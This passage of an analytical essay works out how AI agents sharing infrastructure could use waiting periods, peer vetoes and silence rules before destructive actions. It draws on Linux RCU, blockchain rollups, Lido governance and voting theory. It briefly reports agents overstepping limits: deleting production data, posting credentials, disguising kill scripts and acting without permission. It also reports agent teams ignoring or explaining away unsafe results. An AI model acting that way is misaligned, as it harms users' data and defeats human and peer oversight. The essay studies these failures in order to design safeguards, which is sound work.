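Once an agent or a person has seen a secret, a delay or veto can't undo the exposure, and the owner has to replace the secret. The agent in the PocketOS case had read the access token before it deleted anything, so it would still have had the token if the deletion had been delayed. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent posted working credentials to the message board, where its peers could copy them immediately. A veto could stop an agent that announces a plan to publish a password, but agents read files all the time, and requiring them to announce each read would halt their work.

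Peers also cannot veto an action that nobody announces. A rule requiring announcements would have depended on the cooperation of the agents that disguised their kill scripts in the backend experiment. A delay in the host's own software applies whether or not the agent tells anyone, but it covers only particular commands. Railway's delay applied to volumes deleted through the dashboard but not through the API, and a delay on deleting a volume does not stop an agent from emptying the database inside it.

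Lemkin's agent said it had done something like this by running database commands. Replit keeps a continuous history of the production database so that customers can undo such changes. By default, they can restore the database to any second in the past seven days, but they lose everything users have entered since that moment.

Some damage appears only after the grace period ends. Janz and colleagues distinguish conflicts that people or software can find by inspecting the plans from conflicts that emerge only when the system is running. In their example, one action tilts an antenna to improve a mobile network's coverage, and a power-saving feature undoes the improvement. The two actions concern different equipment and both look harmless in the plans, so neither agent has a reason to object to the other's announcement. A longer grace period would not help, because neither action has an effect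 that a peer could notice until it is carried out. Janz and colleagues recommend testing such actions on a simulated copy of the network first and checking their effects afterwards.

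## How long the waiting period must be

The waiting period must be long enough for a peer to see the announcement, judge whether the action would do harm, and get an objection to the agent that announced it. On a message board, most of that time will usually pass before anybody reads the notice. In the build-cache example, B reads A's message only after ten minutes but needs just a few seconds to judge it. A must also check for replies immediately before it deletes anything, or B's veto could arrive in time and go unread.

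### The chance of an objection in time

Agents read messages at irregular times. A simple model therefore treats objections to a harmful action as arriving at random, at an average rate r. The chance that at least one arrives within a wait of length W is then

q(W) = 1 − exp(−rW),

which is the q of the earlier inequality.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that six peers each read the board every ten minutes on average and recognise the fault in half of their readings. Together they raise 6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.3 objections a minute. With a 40-second window, like the one in the Hugging Face incident, they would catch about 18% of harmful actions, and with a ten-minute window about 95%. To catch 95% within 40 seconds, each peer would have to read the board every 40 seconds. Extending the window from ten minutes to twenty raises the figure only to 99.8%.

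The model optimistically assumes that a peer that misses the fault once may still spot it at the next reading. If each peer either recognises the fault at its first reading or never does, a ten-minute wait catches it 90% of the time. No wait can catch it more than 98.4% of the time, because there is a 1 in 64 chance that none of the six peers will ever recognise it.

The formula also leaves out the time a peer needs to judge the action. If a peer has to run a two-minute test before it can object, the formula applies only to the rest of the wait. A ten-minute wait then catches 91%, and a 40-second wait catches nothing.

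### The wait that costs least

Let p again be the chance that the action does harm and L the loss if it does, and let c be the cost of each minute of waiting. The expected cost of a wait of length W is

cW + pL × exp(−rW).

The first term grows steadily with the wait, while the second shrinks as objections have more time to arrive. One more minute is worth waiting as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. The two are equal when r p L × exp(−rW) = c, so the best wait is

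W = (1/r) ln(r p L / c).

This counts the whole wait as a cost even when a veto ends it early, a small error if harm is rare.

If r p L is no larger than c, the best wait is zero, because the first minute prevents the most loss and even that isn't enough to justify waiting.

The table applies the formula to the build cache. The earlier figures were a 5% chance of harm and a loss of forty hours if there is no backup, so the expected loss, pL, is 120 minutes of work.

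| Situation | r, per minute | pL, minutes | c | Best wait | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, A idle while it waits | 0.3 | 120 | 1 | 12 minutes | 97% |
| No backup, A has other work to do | 0.3 | 120 | 0.1 | 20 minutes | 99.7% |
| A backup can restore the cache in ten minutes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | none | none |
| Only C can object, and reads once an hour | 1/60 | 120 | 1 | 42 minutes | 50% |
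| Only C can object, and reads every three hours | 1/180 | 120 | 1 | none | none |

The last two rows show that slower peers justify a longer wait only up to a point. With A idle and an expected loss of 120 minutes, the best wait is never longer than 44 minutes, however slowly the peers read. In general, the limit is pL/(c × e), where e is about 2.718. If C reads only every three hours, A would lose more time than it saves by waiting long enough for a reasonable chance of an answer.

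A best wait of zero does not make the deletion safe in that case, because the formula only compares waits of different lengths and assumes that A will delete the cache if nobody objects. The expected loss is two hours and A has no practical way to hear from C in time, so A should probably look for disk space elsewhere.

### How often agents read messages

No published study appears to directly measure r, how quickly agents object to a peer's announcement. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It describes a system in which two or four coding agents share a board and a list of tasks. Each agent has instructions to read the board when it starts, before it takes up a new subproblem or a new theory about a bug, before it assembles its final solution, and before it submits. How often it reads therefore depends on its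 progress rather than on elapsed time.

Mao and colleagues do not report how often agents read the board, but how often they copied files from it gives a rough idea. Across 720 runs, agents did so 5,237 times, or about seven times per run. Runs lasted about half an hour on average, so agents made a copy about every four minutes. They had good reason to look, because the board held results they could use. A board that carried only warnings might get less attention.

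Peers that read the board after each step of their work also leave long gaps between readings, and an announcement is most likely to fall into one of them. A peer that reads the board after each of nine one-minute steps and again after a 51-minute test reads it every six minutes on average. But a notice has an 85% chance of being posted during the test if it goes up at a random moment, and the peer takes almost 22 minutes on average to see it. A waiting period based on the average interval between readings would therefore be much too short.

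If the six peers in the example read the board every five minutes instead of ten, A's best wait falls from 12 minutes to 7. But reading costs money, because the model has to process everything it reads. Mao and colleagues found that reading the board accounted for 2 to 4% of the total cost with Claude Opus 5.5 and 8 to 18% with GPT-6 Astra. They also gave idle agents a cheaper option, a waiting command that returns as soon as a peer posts something or ends its session, and after 25 seconds at most. A peer running this command would see A's notice almost at once.

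### How well agents judge elapsed time

The acting agent has to know when the wait is over, and language models are bad at this. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four model families on 68 tasks. Before starting, the models overestimated how long they would take by a factor of 4 to 7, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Their estimates afterwards were off by about a factor of 10 in either direction, and in longer, multi-step tasks they were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

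An agent that overestimates how long its work takes might fill a ten-minute grace period with what it thinks is ten minutes of other work and return after about two minutes. At the rate of 0.3 objections a minute, the shorter wait would catch 35 to 53% of harmful actions, instead of the 95% caught in the full ten minutes.

Periods of inactivity are even harder for a model to time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could in principle use the number of tokens it has produced to estimate how much time has passed while it writes. It produces none on standby, so it can only infer the length of the pause from information that arrives later.

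Adding timestamps to messages may not be enough for agents to account for elapsed time. According to *AgentTime* (2026), an earlier test called TicToc checked whether agents consider the age of their information when deciding whether to look something up again, and agents kept failing even with timestamps. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) also tried a simpler format that states the time since the last message, such as "2 minutes passed", so that the model doesn't have to do the subtraction. The safest arrangement is to have software, rather than the agent, keep the deadline and block the deletion until the deadline has passed.

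### Waiting for earlier users to finish

Read-copy-update (RCU), a method used in the Linux kernel, avoids having to choose a length at all. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and its processors constantly read lists in memory that other processors are changing. If one processor frees the memory of a list item while another is still reading it, the reader may find something else there. The Linux kernel documentation's *RCU Concepts* explains how RCU prevents this:

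1. The processor making the change removes the item from the list, so that no new reader can find it.
2. It waits until every reader that might already have found the item has finished. Kernel developers call this wait a grace period, although nobody can object during it.
3. It frees the memory.

A steady stream of new readers cannot prolong the wait. *A Tour Through RCU's Requirements* (McKenney, 2015) explains that the kernel waits only for readers that started before the grace period, because later ones cannot reach the removed item.

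Readers do not have to report that they are done. In the basic version, code that is reading may not pause, hand over to an ordinary program or let its processor go idle. Once a processor does one of these things, all earlier reading on it must be over. The grace period ends when the kernel has detected this on every processor.

For the build cache, A would first change the setting that points new builds to the cache. It would delete the folder only after every build that started before the change had ended. B's build would be safe whether it took ten minutes or three hours, and B would not have to read any messages. But like a lock, this method protects only current users, so C would still lose its library.

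One of RCU's first uses, which McKenney describes, worked more like an announcement. Programs on a group of computers had to operate more carefully while the system that managed their locks recovered from a failure. The recovery code set a shared marker to "want recovery", then waited for every operation that might have started before the change to finish before starting the recovery. Operations that started later saw the marker and ran more carefully. Agents could use the same method to make sure that every peer has either finished its current step or seen the notice.

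A grace period that waits for readers to finish cannot end if one of them never does. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Using RCU's CPU Stall Detector*, this can happen when a high-priority task interrupts a low-priority one in the middle of a read and keeps it from running again. The kernel then cannot free any memory that depends on the grace period, and the machine eventually runs out of memory and hangs. The kernel prints a warning, normally after 21 seconds, which helps a person find the cause but does not end the wait.

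An RCU reader also must not wait for a grace period, since it could end up waiting for itself. Two agents could get stuck in the same way if each wanted to delete something the other was using and waited for the other to finish.

### Waiting out an attacker

Optimistic rollups need a long waiting period because someone may try to block an objection. A rollup processes transactions outside Ethereum, a public blockchain, to save costs, and posts only a claim about the result. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, under which the claim comes with a deposit and anyone may challenge it during a set period. If nobody does, the claim stands, so one missed objection could let a thief withdraw other people's money. In February 2025, the three leading rollups held more than $30 billion.

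The major rollups allow roughly seven days for a challenge. The *Stage 1 update* from L2BEAT, an organisation that rates rollups, assigns only one of these days to making the challenge and settling the dispute. The other six are there so that the challenge can still get through if a majority of the computers that run Ethereum suppress it. The remaining users would then need time to detect the attack, agree on a new version of the blockchain that excludes the attackers, and switch to it.

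L2BEAT now accepts a five-day waiting period for rollups at an intermediate stage of development, whose users already have to trust a council that can change the software immediately. One day covers attackers who bribe others to exclude challenges, and four days cover network failures. Four days is about eight times as long as the longest failures in Ethereum's history, which lasted about 12 hours.

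Berger and colleagues work out how a longer wait makes bribery more expensive. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and in the simplest version of their model, attacker and defender bid for each block. Let T be the number of blocks in the challenge period, N the number of messages the defender must get through, and D the defender's budget. The attacker can be sure of winning only with a budget of at least

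((T − N + 1) / N) × D.

The defender can spread its budget over N bids, but the attacker has to match almost every one of them. A day contains 7,200 blocks, so if the defender needs to send one message in that time, the attacker needs 7,200 times the defender's budget. L2BEAT's figures are consistent with this ratio, with a defender needing about $14 million to get a message in within a day against an attacker with $100 billion. If a dispute takes 50 messages, the defender's advantage falls to about 1,000 times, even with a full week.

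This protection depends on obstruction costing money. Posting on the Hugging Face message board was free, so an agent could have buried a notice under thousands of messages, and a longer wait would have helped much less.

### Delay attacks and BoLD

An attacker may also want to keep a dispute from ending. Offchain Labs' *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* defines a delay attack as one that prevents or postpones the confirmation of any result, without trying to get a false one accepted. The original 2018 design of Arbitrum, the company's rollup and one of the largest, had no defence against this. An attacker could keep the system from ever confirming a result by making one false claim after another, losing a deposit each time.

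A later version, in use from 2020, guaranteed progress but held each participant's disputes one at a time. An attacker with ten deposits could put one on a false claim and nine on the true one. The attacker could then use the nine to challenge the false claim in turn, losing each dispute on purpose and as slowly as possible, before an honest participant got a chance. N deposits could delay withdrawals by roughly N challenge periods, or about two months for ten deposits. Offchain Labs therefore let only approved participants take part in disputes.

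Arbitrum's current protocol, BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), removes this weakness by running all disputes in parallel. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes the steps:

1. A participant posts a claim with a deposit. If nobody disagrees within about 6.4 days, the claim stands.
2. Anyone who disagrees posts a rival claim, also with a deposit.
3. The two sides repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of computation until they have found a single instruction on which they disagree.
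4. A program on Ethereum runs that instruction and rejects the proof from the side that got it wrong.
5. Throughout the dispute, a clock runs in favour of whichever side is waiting for a reply. If one side's clock reaches the full challenge period, that side's claim wins.

The deposit is tied to the claim rather than to the person who made it, so one honest participant can defend the true claim against any number of opponents. A dispute lasts at most about 15 days, which covers two challenge periods, two days in which a council can intervene, and a short allowance for computation.

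If every reply to A's announcement restarted a ten-minute grace period, two peers arguing about the cache could keep the deletion on hold all night without meaning to obstruct it. A rule like BoLD's would prevent this by giving each side a total time allowance for the whole dispute.

The part of the wait that relies on silence can be shorter if there is positive evidence that the action is sound. The rollup Base used to make every withdrawal wait at least seven days. Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026) reports the launch of an upgrade on May 28, 2026. Since then, Base has allowed a one-day wait if two independent methods confirm the same result. One repeats the computation inside sealed hardware, and the other produces a mathematical proof that the result is correct. With only one confirmation, the longer wait still applies. In the formula, such a check lowers p, the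 chance of harm. If a check of the cache's recent users cut p from 5% to 0.5%, A's best wait would fall from 12 minutes to about 4.

### A delay that grows with protest

Lido changes the length of a waiting period after it has begun. Lido stakes ether, Ethereum's currency, for its users and gives them a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to the system. A change could harm stETH holders, so a mechanism called dual governance gives them time to leave before the change takes effect. Under Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, they protest by locking their stETH in a special account.

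The thresholds are in Lido's *Dual Governance*, a note on the parameters. A decision always waits at least three days. If protesters lock 1% of all stETH, the delay rises to five days, and from there it grows in proportion to the amount locked, up to 45 days. With R as the locked share in per cent, the delay between the two thresholds is

5 + 40 × (R − 1) / 9 days.

When the protesters' share of stETH is 4%, for example, the waiting period is about 18 days. If the share reaches 10%, a "rage quit" begins. The protesters' stETH is then queued for withdrawal, and no decision covered by the mechanism can take effect until all of it has left.

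A small protest gives other holders more time to notice the decision and join in. It also allows a settlement, because the LDO holders can cancel the decision and the protesters can take back their stETH before a rage quit. Lido makes the protesters keep their stETH locked for at least five hours.

The delay is so long because holders may need time to withdraw as well as object. All withdrawals from staking go through one queue with limited capacity, and Lido explains that a large exit can take weeks or months. It makes sense for the delay to grow linearly, since twice as many people need roughly twice as long to get through the queue.

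The case for such a steep increase is weaker when agents are deciding whether to delete a cache. From a protest, A mainly learns that harm is more likely than it thought. If objections raise p from 5% to 50%, the best wait grows from 12 minutes to less than 20, because p appears inside a logarithm. A longer extension is justified if peers need time to act, such as by copying the library elsewhere.

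A variable delay also needs a limit. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software with mathematical proofs, proved one for Lido's protest phase. Unless a rage quit begins, the phase ends within a fixed margin of the delay for the largest amount locked at any time. The proof assumes that the software moves from one phase to the next as soon as it can. A rage quit has no such limit and lasts as long as the withdrawals do.

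### Agents that pause, stop or forget

A fixed wait is the easiest to announce and enforce, but it must be long enough for the slowest relevant peer, so A would have to wait even if all the others had read the notice within seconds. The wait also continues while peers are stopped. A ten-minute wait that began just after the mass stoppage in the Hugging Face incident would have given the stopped agents no chance to object. A better rule would count only the minutes in which the relevant peers are running. If the wait were measured in an agent's steps or tokens instead, a faster model would shorten it. Arbitrum had a similar problem. Its developers set the challenge period as a number of blocks, assuming each took 13 seconds, and the period shrank to 6 days and 8 hours when Ethereum switched to 12-second blocks.

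An event-based wait can work much better than a fixed one if A knows whose answer it needs. Suppose only C can object, and C reads once an hour on average. The best fixed wait is 42 minutes, but it fails to prevent half of the harm, so waiting and expected loss together come to about 102 minutes for A and C. If software could tell A when C had read the notice, A would wait 60 minutes on average and all of the harm would be prevented, provided C recognises the problem. Waiting for everybody takes much longer. With six peers that each read every ten minutes on average, the last one takes about 25 minutes on average to read the notice, twice as long as the best fixed wait for that group. Agents would therefore have to register which shared objects they use, so that A can wait only for those affected.

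A paused peer can hold up an event-based wait forever, like the interrupted task in the kernel. Mao and colleagues' system partly addresses this. Its software, rather than the agents, records whether each agent is starting, is running or has ended, and the instructions forbid waiting for an agent that has ended. This is sensible when agents are waiting for another agent's contribution, but riskier for a deletion, because the agent that has ended may have left files that its owner still needs. A paused agent needs separate treatment, such as a maximum wait after which the silence rule applies or a person decides.

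A waiting period that grows with protests lets most harmless actions through quickly and reserves long delays for disputed ones. However, the delay grows only if somebody reads the notice and protests during the initial period. Lido's initial period of three days suits people who check on their money every day or two. If all the agents that use a cache are paused, nobody can lodge the first protest, and the delay stays at its minimum.

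Resets cause trouble for all three designs. Agent C may read A's notice, have no objection, and then be reset to a state from before it read the notice. The record still shows that C has seen the notice, but C no longer remembers it and may start a build that uses the cache. After a reset, the software should therefore mark the notice as unread for that agent and show it again. If A is reset, it may forget B's veto or announce the same deletion again with a new deadline. The software that holds the deadline must therefore also store the objections, outside any agent's memory.

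## How many peers may veto, and what their silence means

The calculations so far count only the harmful actions that peers stop. But peers also object to harmless actions by mistake, and each additional peer with a veto makes a mistaken objection more likely. A rule therefore has to specify how many objections stop an action, as well as how long the agent waits for them.

### One veto, two or three

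Suppose that n peers all read an announcement in time. Each objects to a harmful action with probability d and to a harmless one with probability f, independently of the others. If one veto is enough, the peers stop a harmful action with probability

1 − (1 − d)^n

and a harmless one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If d is 0.5 and f is 0.05, a single peer misses half of the harmful actions and blocks one harmless action in twenty. Ten such peers stop 99.9% of harmful actions but also block 40% of harmless ones. If 5% of announced actions are harmful, as in the build-cache example, 100 announcements lead to about 5 justified vetoes and 38 false ones.

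If the rule requires m vetoes, the chance of stopping a harmful action is the chance that at least m peers object. This is the sum, for j from m to n, of

(n choose j) × d^j × (1 − d)^(n − j).

For harmless actions, f takes the place of d. With ten peers, the results are:

| Vetoes required | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 8.6% |
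| 3 | 94.5% | 1.2% |
| 6 (a majority) | 37.7% | under 0.001% |

Requiring a second veto lets through about one more of every 100 harmful actions and over 30 more of every 100 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much is lost through each kind of error. With a 5% chance of harm, requiring one veto gives the lowest expected loss only if a harmful action loses more than about 610 times as much as a false veto. Two vetoes are best if the ratio is between 32 and 610, and three if it is somewhat lower. In the build-cache example, the possible loss is forty hours. If a false veto makes A spend an hour looking for disk space elsewhere, the ratio is 40, and the rule should require two vetoes.

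Under that rule, C would lose its library. Only C knows that it needs the library, so no other peer would cast the second veto. The formulas treat the peers as equally good judges of the same question, but a peer that uses the object knows something the others do not. It would be better to let one veto from a registered user stop the action, and to require two from peers that merely think the action is a bad idea.

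A second veto also takes longer to arrive. With the six peers from the earlier example, a ten-minute wait brings at least one veto 95% of the time, but vetoes from two different peers only 76% of the time. Raising that 76% to 95% requires a wait of about 17 minutes.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any decision-maker can take up a project alone, even if others have rejected it.

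If any peer can veto, a group of agents is a hierarchy in this sense, even though no agent ranks above another. Agents that can each change a server without asking the others form a polyarchy. With two decision-makers and the error rates above, a hierarchy lets through 25% of harmful actions and 90% of harmless ones, while a polyarchy lets through 75% of harmful actions and almost all harmless ones.

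In the 1984 working-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favor polyarchies were the more plausible ones. That conclusion does not carry over easily to deleting shared data, where an agent may save half an hour by deleting something that a peer needs forty hours to replace. When the possible loss is so much larger than the gain, it makes sense to accept more false vetoes.

Requiring two or three vetoes falls between the two forms. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best size and level of consensus for a committee, taking into account the cost of evaluating each project. A larger committee can let through fewer harmful actions and also stop fewer harmless ones if the veto threshold rises with its size. Twenty peers with a threshold of five vetoes would stop 99.4% of harmful actions and only 0.3% of harmless ones.

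This improvement requires twice as many peers to read and judge every announcement. More generally, Sah (1991) cites an engineering theorem showing that unreliable components can form a completely reliable system only if there are infinitely many of them. The calculation also depends on peers making mistakes independently, which copies of the same model may not do.

Asking the peers one at a time saves little. The process ends at the first veto, but most actions are harmless and pass most of the peers. If one veto is enough to block an action, a harmless action still takes about eight readings on average instead of ten, and the waits for each answer add up.

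### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a problem that arises whenever several agents can each take the same action alone.

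In their model, n agents want to act only if the action would benefit everyone. Each agent's estimate of the benefit is the true value plus a random error. If the action is in fact harmful and each agent has a chance e of wrongly thinking it beneficial, at least one of them acts with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of getting the sign wrong. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. No agent in the model is selfish and the estimates are right on average, but harm still happens because only the most optimistic agent's estimate matters.

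A veto prevents this, but it gives the decision to the most pessimistic agent instead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this case is formally equivalent to the first with the sign reversed. If the action's true value is +1 and any of ten peers can veto it, at least one of them blocks it 82% of the time. Their examples include the vetoes held by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. They also cite a Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld if everything weeps for him, but one giantess refuses.

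The two errors are equally likely in the model but often not equally harmful. After a mistaken veto, A can announce the deletion again tomorrow with a better explanation, but C cannot get its library back once it is deleted. This favours a veto for irreversible actions. The unilateralist's curse does less damage when an action is easy to reverse, although Bostrom and colleagues warn that agents who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

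An agent can reduce the problem by considering what would follow if its own judgement decided the matter. A peer with a veto should therefore assume that it is the most pessimistic of the group and that all the others approve. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for the case in which any one agent can act alone, assuming that true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. An agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. By symmetry, one of four peers with a veto should object only if its estimate is below −1.

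Such restraint would reduce false vetoes, but it would lead peers to keep some justified doubts to themselves. It also requires a peer to know roughly how many others could object, which an agent on an open message board may not know. C would be wrong to hold back, because it knows whether it needs the library.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest leaving the decision to a majority vote or to one member of the group. In their model, a majority vote works well because an agent is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. With the error rates in the table, a majority vote would stop only 38% of harmful actions, since each peer overlooks half of them. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether everyone affected should vote, not only those able to act. For shared infrastructure, they probably should, since C may need the cache without having permission to delete it.

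The main objection to this advice is that individuals who defied their peers have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes the objection further, as its title indicates. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the curse may have done good in periods when people were too deferential for other reasons. Groups of agents may also already be so cautious that another veto would make things worse.

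### Peer k-oversight

The formulas above give the chance that somebody objects. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) instead count how many agents can prevent each possible harm.

In one example, six factories stand around three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of waste into one of two lakes, and four factories can reach each lake. The factories dump in a fixed order, F1 to F6, and the fish in a lake die only if all four factories that can reach it dump there. If a single AI agent decides for every factory, it can save the fish by spreading the waste evenly, but no other agent can step in if it fails.

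Suppose instead that one agent, Pink, decides for F1, F2 and F3, and another, Purple, decides for the rest. Pink can put one load into each lake. Only two of Purple's factories can reach any one lake, so no lake then receives more than three loads, whatever Purple does. Purple can guarantee the same limit by putting one load into each lake, whatever Pink has done. If any fish die, each agent could have prevented it.

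Mohsen and Naumov call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point during the decision process, it had a strategy that would have avoided all harm no matter what the others did. A decision process has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome that can occur. The single agent provides one-oversight, and Pink and Purple provide two-oversight. Having (k + 1)-oversight protects against k rogue agents working together, so two-oversight protects against one rogue agent.

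The main theorem is that if any division of the decisions among agents achieves k-oversight, some division among only k agents does too. The proof assigns every point in the process a number that measures its distance from harm. The number is 0 at a harmful outcome and at least k at the start. One decision can lower it by at most 1, and every decision includes an option that does not lower it. Agent 1 then gets all the decisions at points numbered 1, agent 2 those at points numbered 2, and so on up to k. Harm can occur only if the number falls through all of these values, so each of the k agents must have chosen an option that lowered the number when another option would not have.

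Mohsen and Naumov also give an algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. For example, two-oversight is impossible with three factories and lakes that die after two loads. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the process.

Applying the definition to vetoes reveals a weakness that the table doesn't show. If any one of ten peers can stop a deletion but all stay silent, the ten peers and the agent that deletes are all responsible for the loss, eleven agents in total. If the rule requires two vetoes, only the acting agent is responsible, because no silent peer could have stopped the deletion alone. Yet the two-veto rule stops 98.9% of harmful actions when the peers do their job. K-oversight describes the worst case, in which a peer can't count on any help from the others.

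An agent is responsible in this sense if it was able to prevent the harm, even if it didn't notice the danger or act on it. Ten peers that never read the message board would count as responsible for the deletion if they had the chance to read it. The definition also doesn't count false vetoes against a process, so a peer that objects to everything satisfies it. Mohsen and Naumov treat all harms alike, and leave to future work a version that requires more responsible agents for more serious harms.

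### Agents that could intervene and do not

Agents in teams often fail to prevent harm that they would prevent alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

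The researchers compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they found harmful results, they were more likely to ignore them, explain them away or treat them as another agent's problem.

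Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close the gap. Requiring a reviewer to approve each part did not close it either, even when the reviewer was told to look for safety problems. This suggests that vetoes may also fall short, since a reviewer that can withhold approval has much the same power as a peer with a veto. The reliable fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. A group that relies on vetoes could similarly appoint one peer to examine every announcement, while leaving the others free to object.

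### The volunteer's dilemma

Peers may stay silent even if they all know an action is harmful. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one member's effort benefits the whole group, so each member would rather leave it to someone else.

Suppose an announced action will cost each of n peers an amount a unless at least one of them objects. Objecting costs the objector c, which is less than a, and the peers decide without seeing what the others do. Let s be the probability that a peer stays silent. A peer that objects loses c. A peer that stays silent loses a only if the other n − 1 peers are silent too, so its expected loss is a × s^(n − 1). In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise every peer would prefer the cheaper choice. Therefore

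s = (c/a)^(1/(n − 1)),

and the probability that nobody objects is

s^n = (c/a)^(n/(n − 1)).

If the burden of objecting is a tenth of the harm, two peers each stay silent 10% of the time, and both do so 1% of the time. With ten peers, each stays silent 77% of the time, and the chance that nobody objects rises to about 8%, approaching 10% as the group grows. Reducing the burden of objecting helps more than making the group smaller. If that burden is a hundredth of the harm, ten peers all stay silent only 0.6% of the time.

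Experiments with people do not support the prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played the volunteer's dilemma once, mostly in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Each member received 10 euros if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, a third of the groups of three had no volunteer, close to the 35% that the theory predicts. The theory predicts 48% for groups of 15, but all 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that larger groups lacked a volunteer less often.

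One explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports an experiment in which between 15 and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether others would learn who had helped. A large group of people is likely to include several who like to help, but among ten copies of one model, either all or none may behave that way. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) also suggests that variety matters. In its mathematical model, bystanders' willingness to help falls more slowly as the crowd grows if they differ more in how much they dislike embarrassment.

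On a message board, peers can see whether anybody has already objected, so each can wait until the last moment. Kopányi-Peuker describes an earlier experiment in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, and in roughly two-thirds of those, the volunteer came forward at the very end. Agents that judge time badly could easily miss the deadline by waiting that long.

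The dilemma arises only when several peers share the harm. C alone would suffer from the loss of its library, so it has a strong reason to object. The problem is worse when the harm falls on someone outside the group, because the peers then lose nothing by staying silent. Only an agent that cares about outsiders will take the trouble to object, as one did when it vetoed the email in the Hugging Face incident.

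### What silence tells the acting agent

Silence is strong evidence that an action is safe if the peers have read the announcement, and almost no evidence if they haven't. Let p be the chance of harm before the announcement. If n peers have all read it and none has objected, the chance of harm is

p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n].

With p at 5% and the same ten peers as before, the chance of harm after silence is less than 0.01%. If there is a 10% chance that none of the peers was reading the board, perhaps because they had all stopped at once, the chance of harm rises to 0.8%, almost a hundred times higher. If the acting agent knows that nobody has read the announcement, the chance is still 5%.

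A peer may read the announcement, see the problem and still not mention it. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that other AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. In one set of tests with two such systems, 68% of a model's reasoning was valid but only 23% of its final answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave in to this pressure. A more compliant peer might find a fault in A's plan and stay silent because everybody else seems to approve.

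In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that took the absence of holds as permission had even less basis for doing so, because it had not asked anyone.

### Lazy consensus at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports volunteer projects that write free software, has a rule called lazy consensus, under which "silence gives assent". A contributor might announce that a patch fixing a bug will go into the code unless someone objects within three days. Apache's voting periods should generally last at least 72 hours so that people in every time zone can take part.

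An objection to a code change is a vote of −1. It counts as a veto only if the voter gives a technical reason, such as a security hole. Nobody can override a valid veto, and it stands until the voter withdraws it. This is the one-veto rule from the table, and the required reason is its main protection against false vetoes.

Under lazy consensus, silence counts as assent. Without it, a code change needs three votes in favour and no veto. Projects that require review before a change goes in can't use lazy consensus for code. A new release of a program needs at least three votes in favour from the project's committee, and more votes in favour than against, so one member cannot block it.

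*How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010) explains that many Apache projects use lazy consensus for routine decisions that they can reverse, and vote on important ones that are hard to reverse. Some projects skip the waiting period for routine changes, so a contributor makes the change at once and reverts it if anybody objects.

### Delayed uploads at Debian

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, has a procedure for owners who do not answer. Every software package has at least one maintainer, but other developers may upload a fix if the maintainer needs help. They put the fix in a public queue called DELAYED, and Debian's software releases it when the delay ends.

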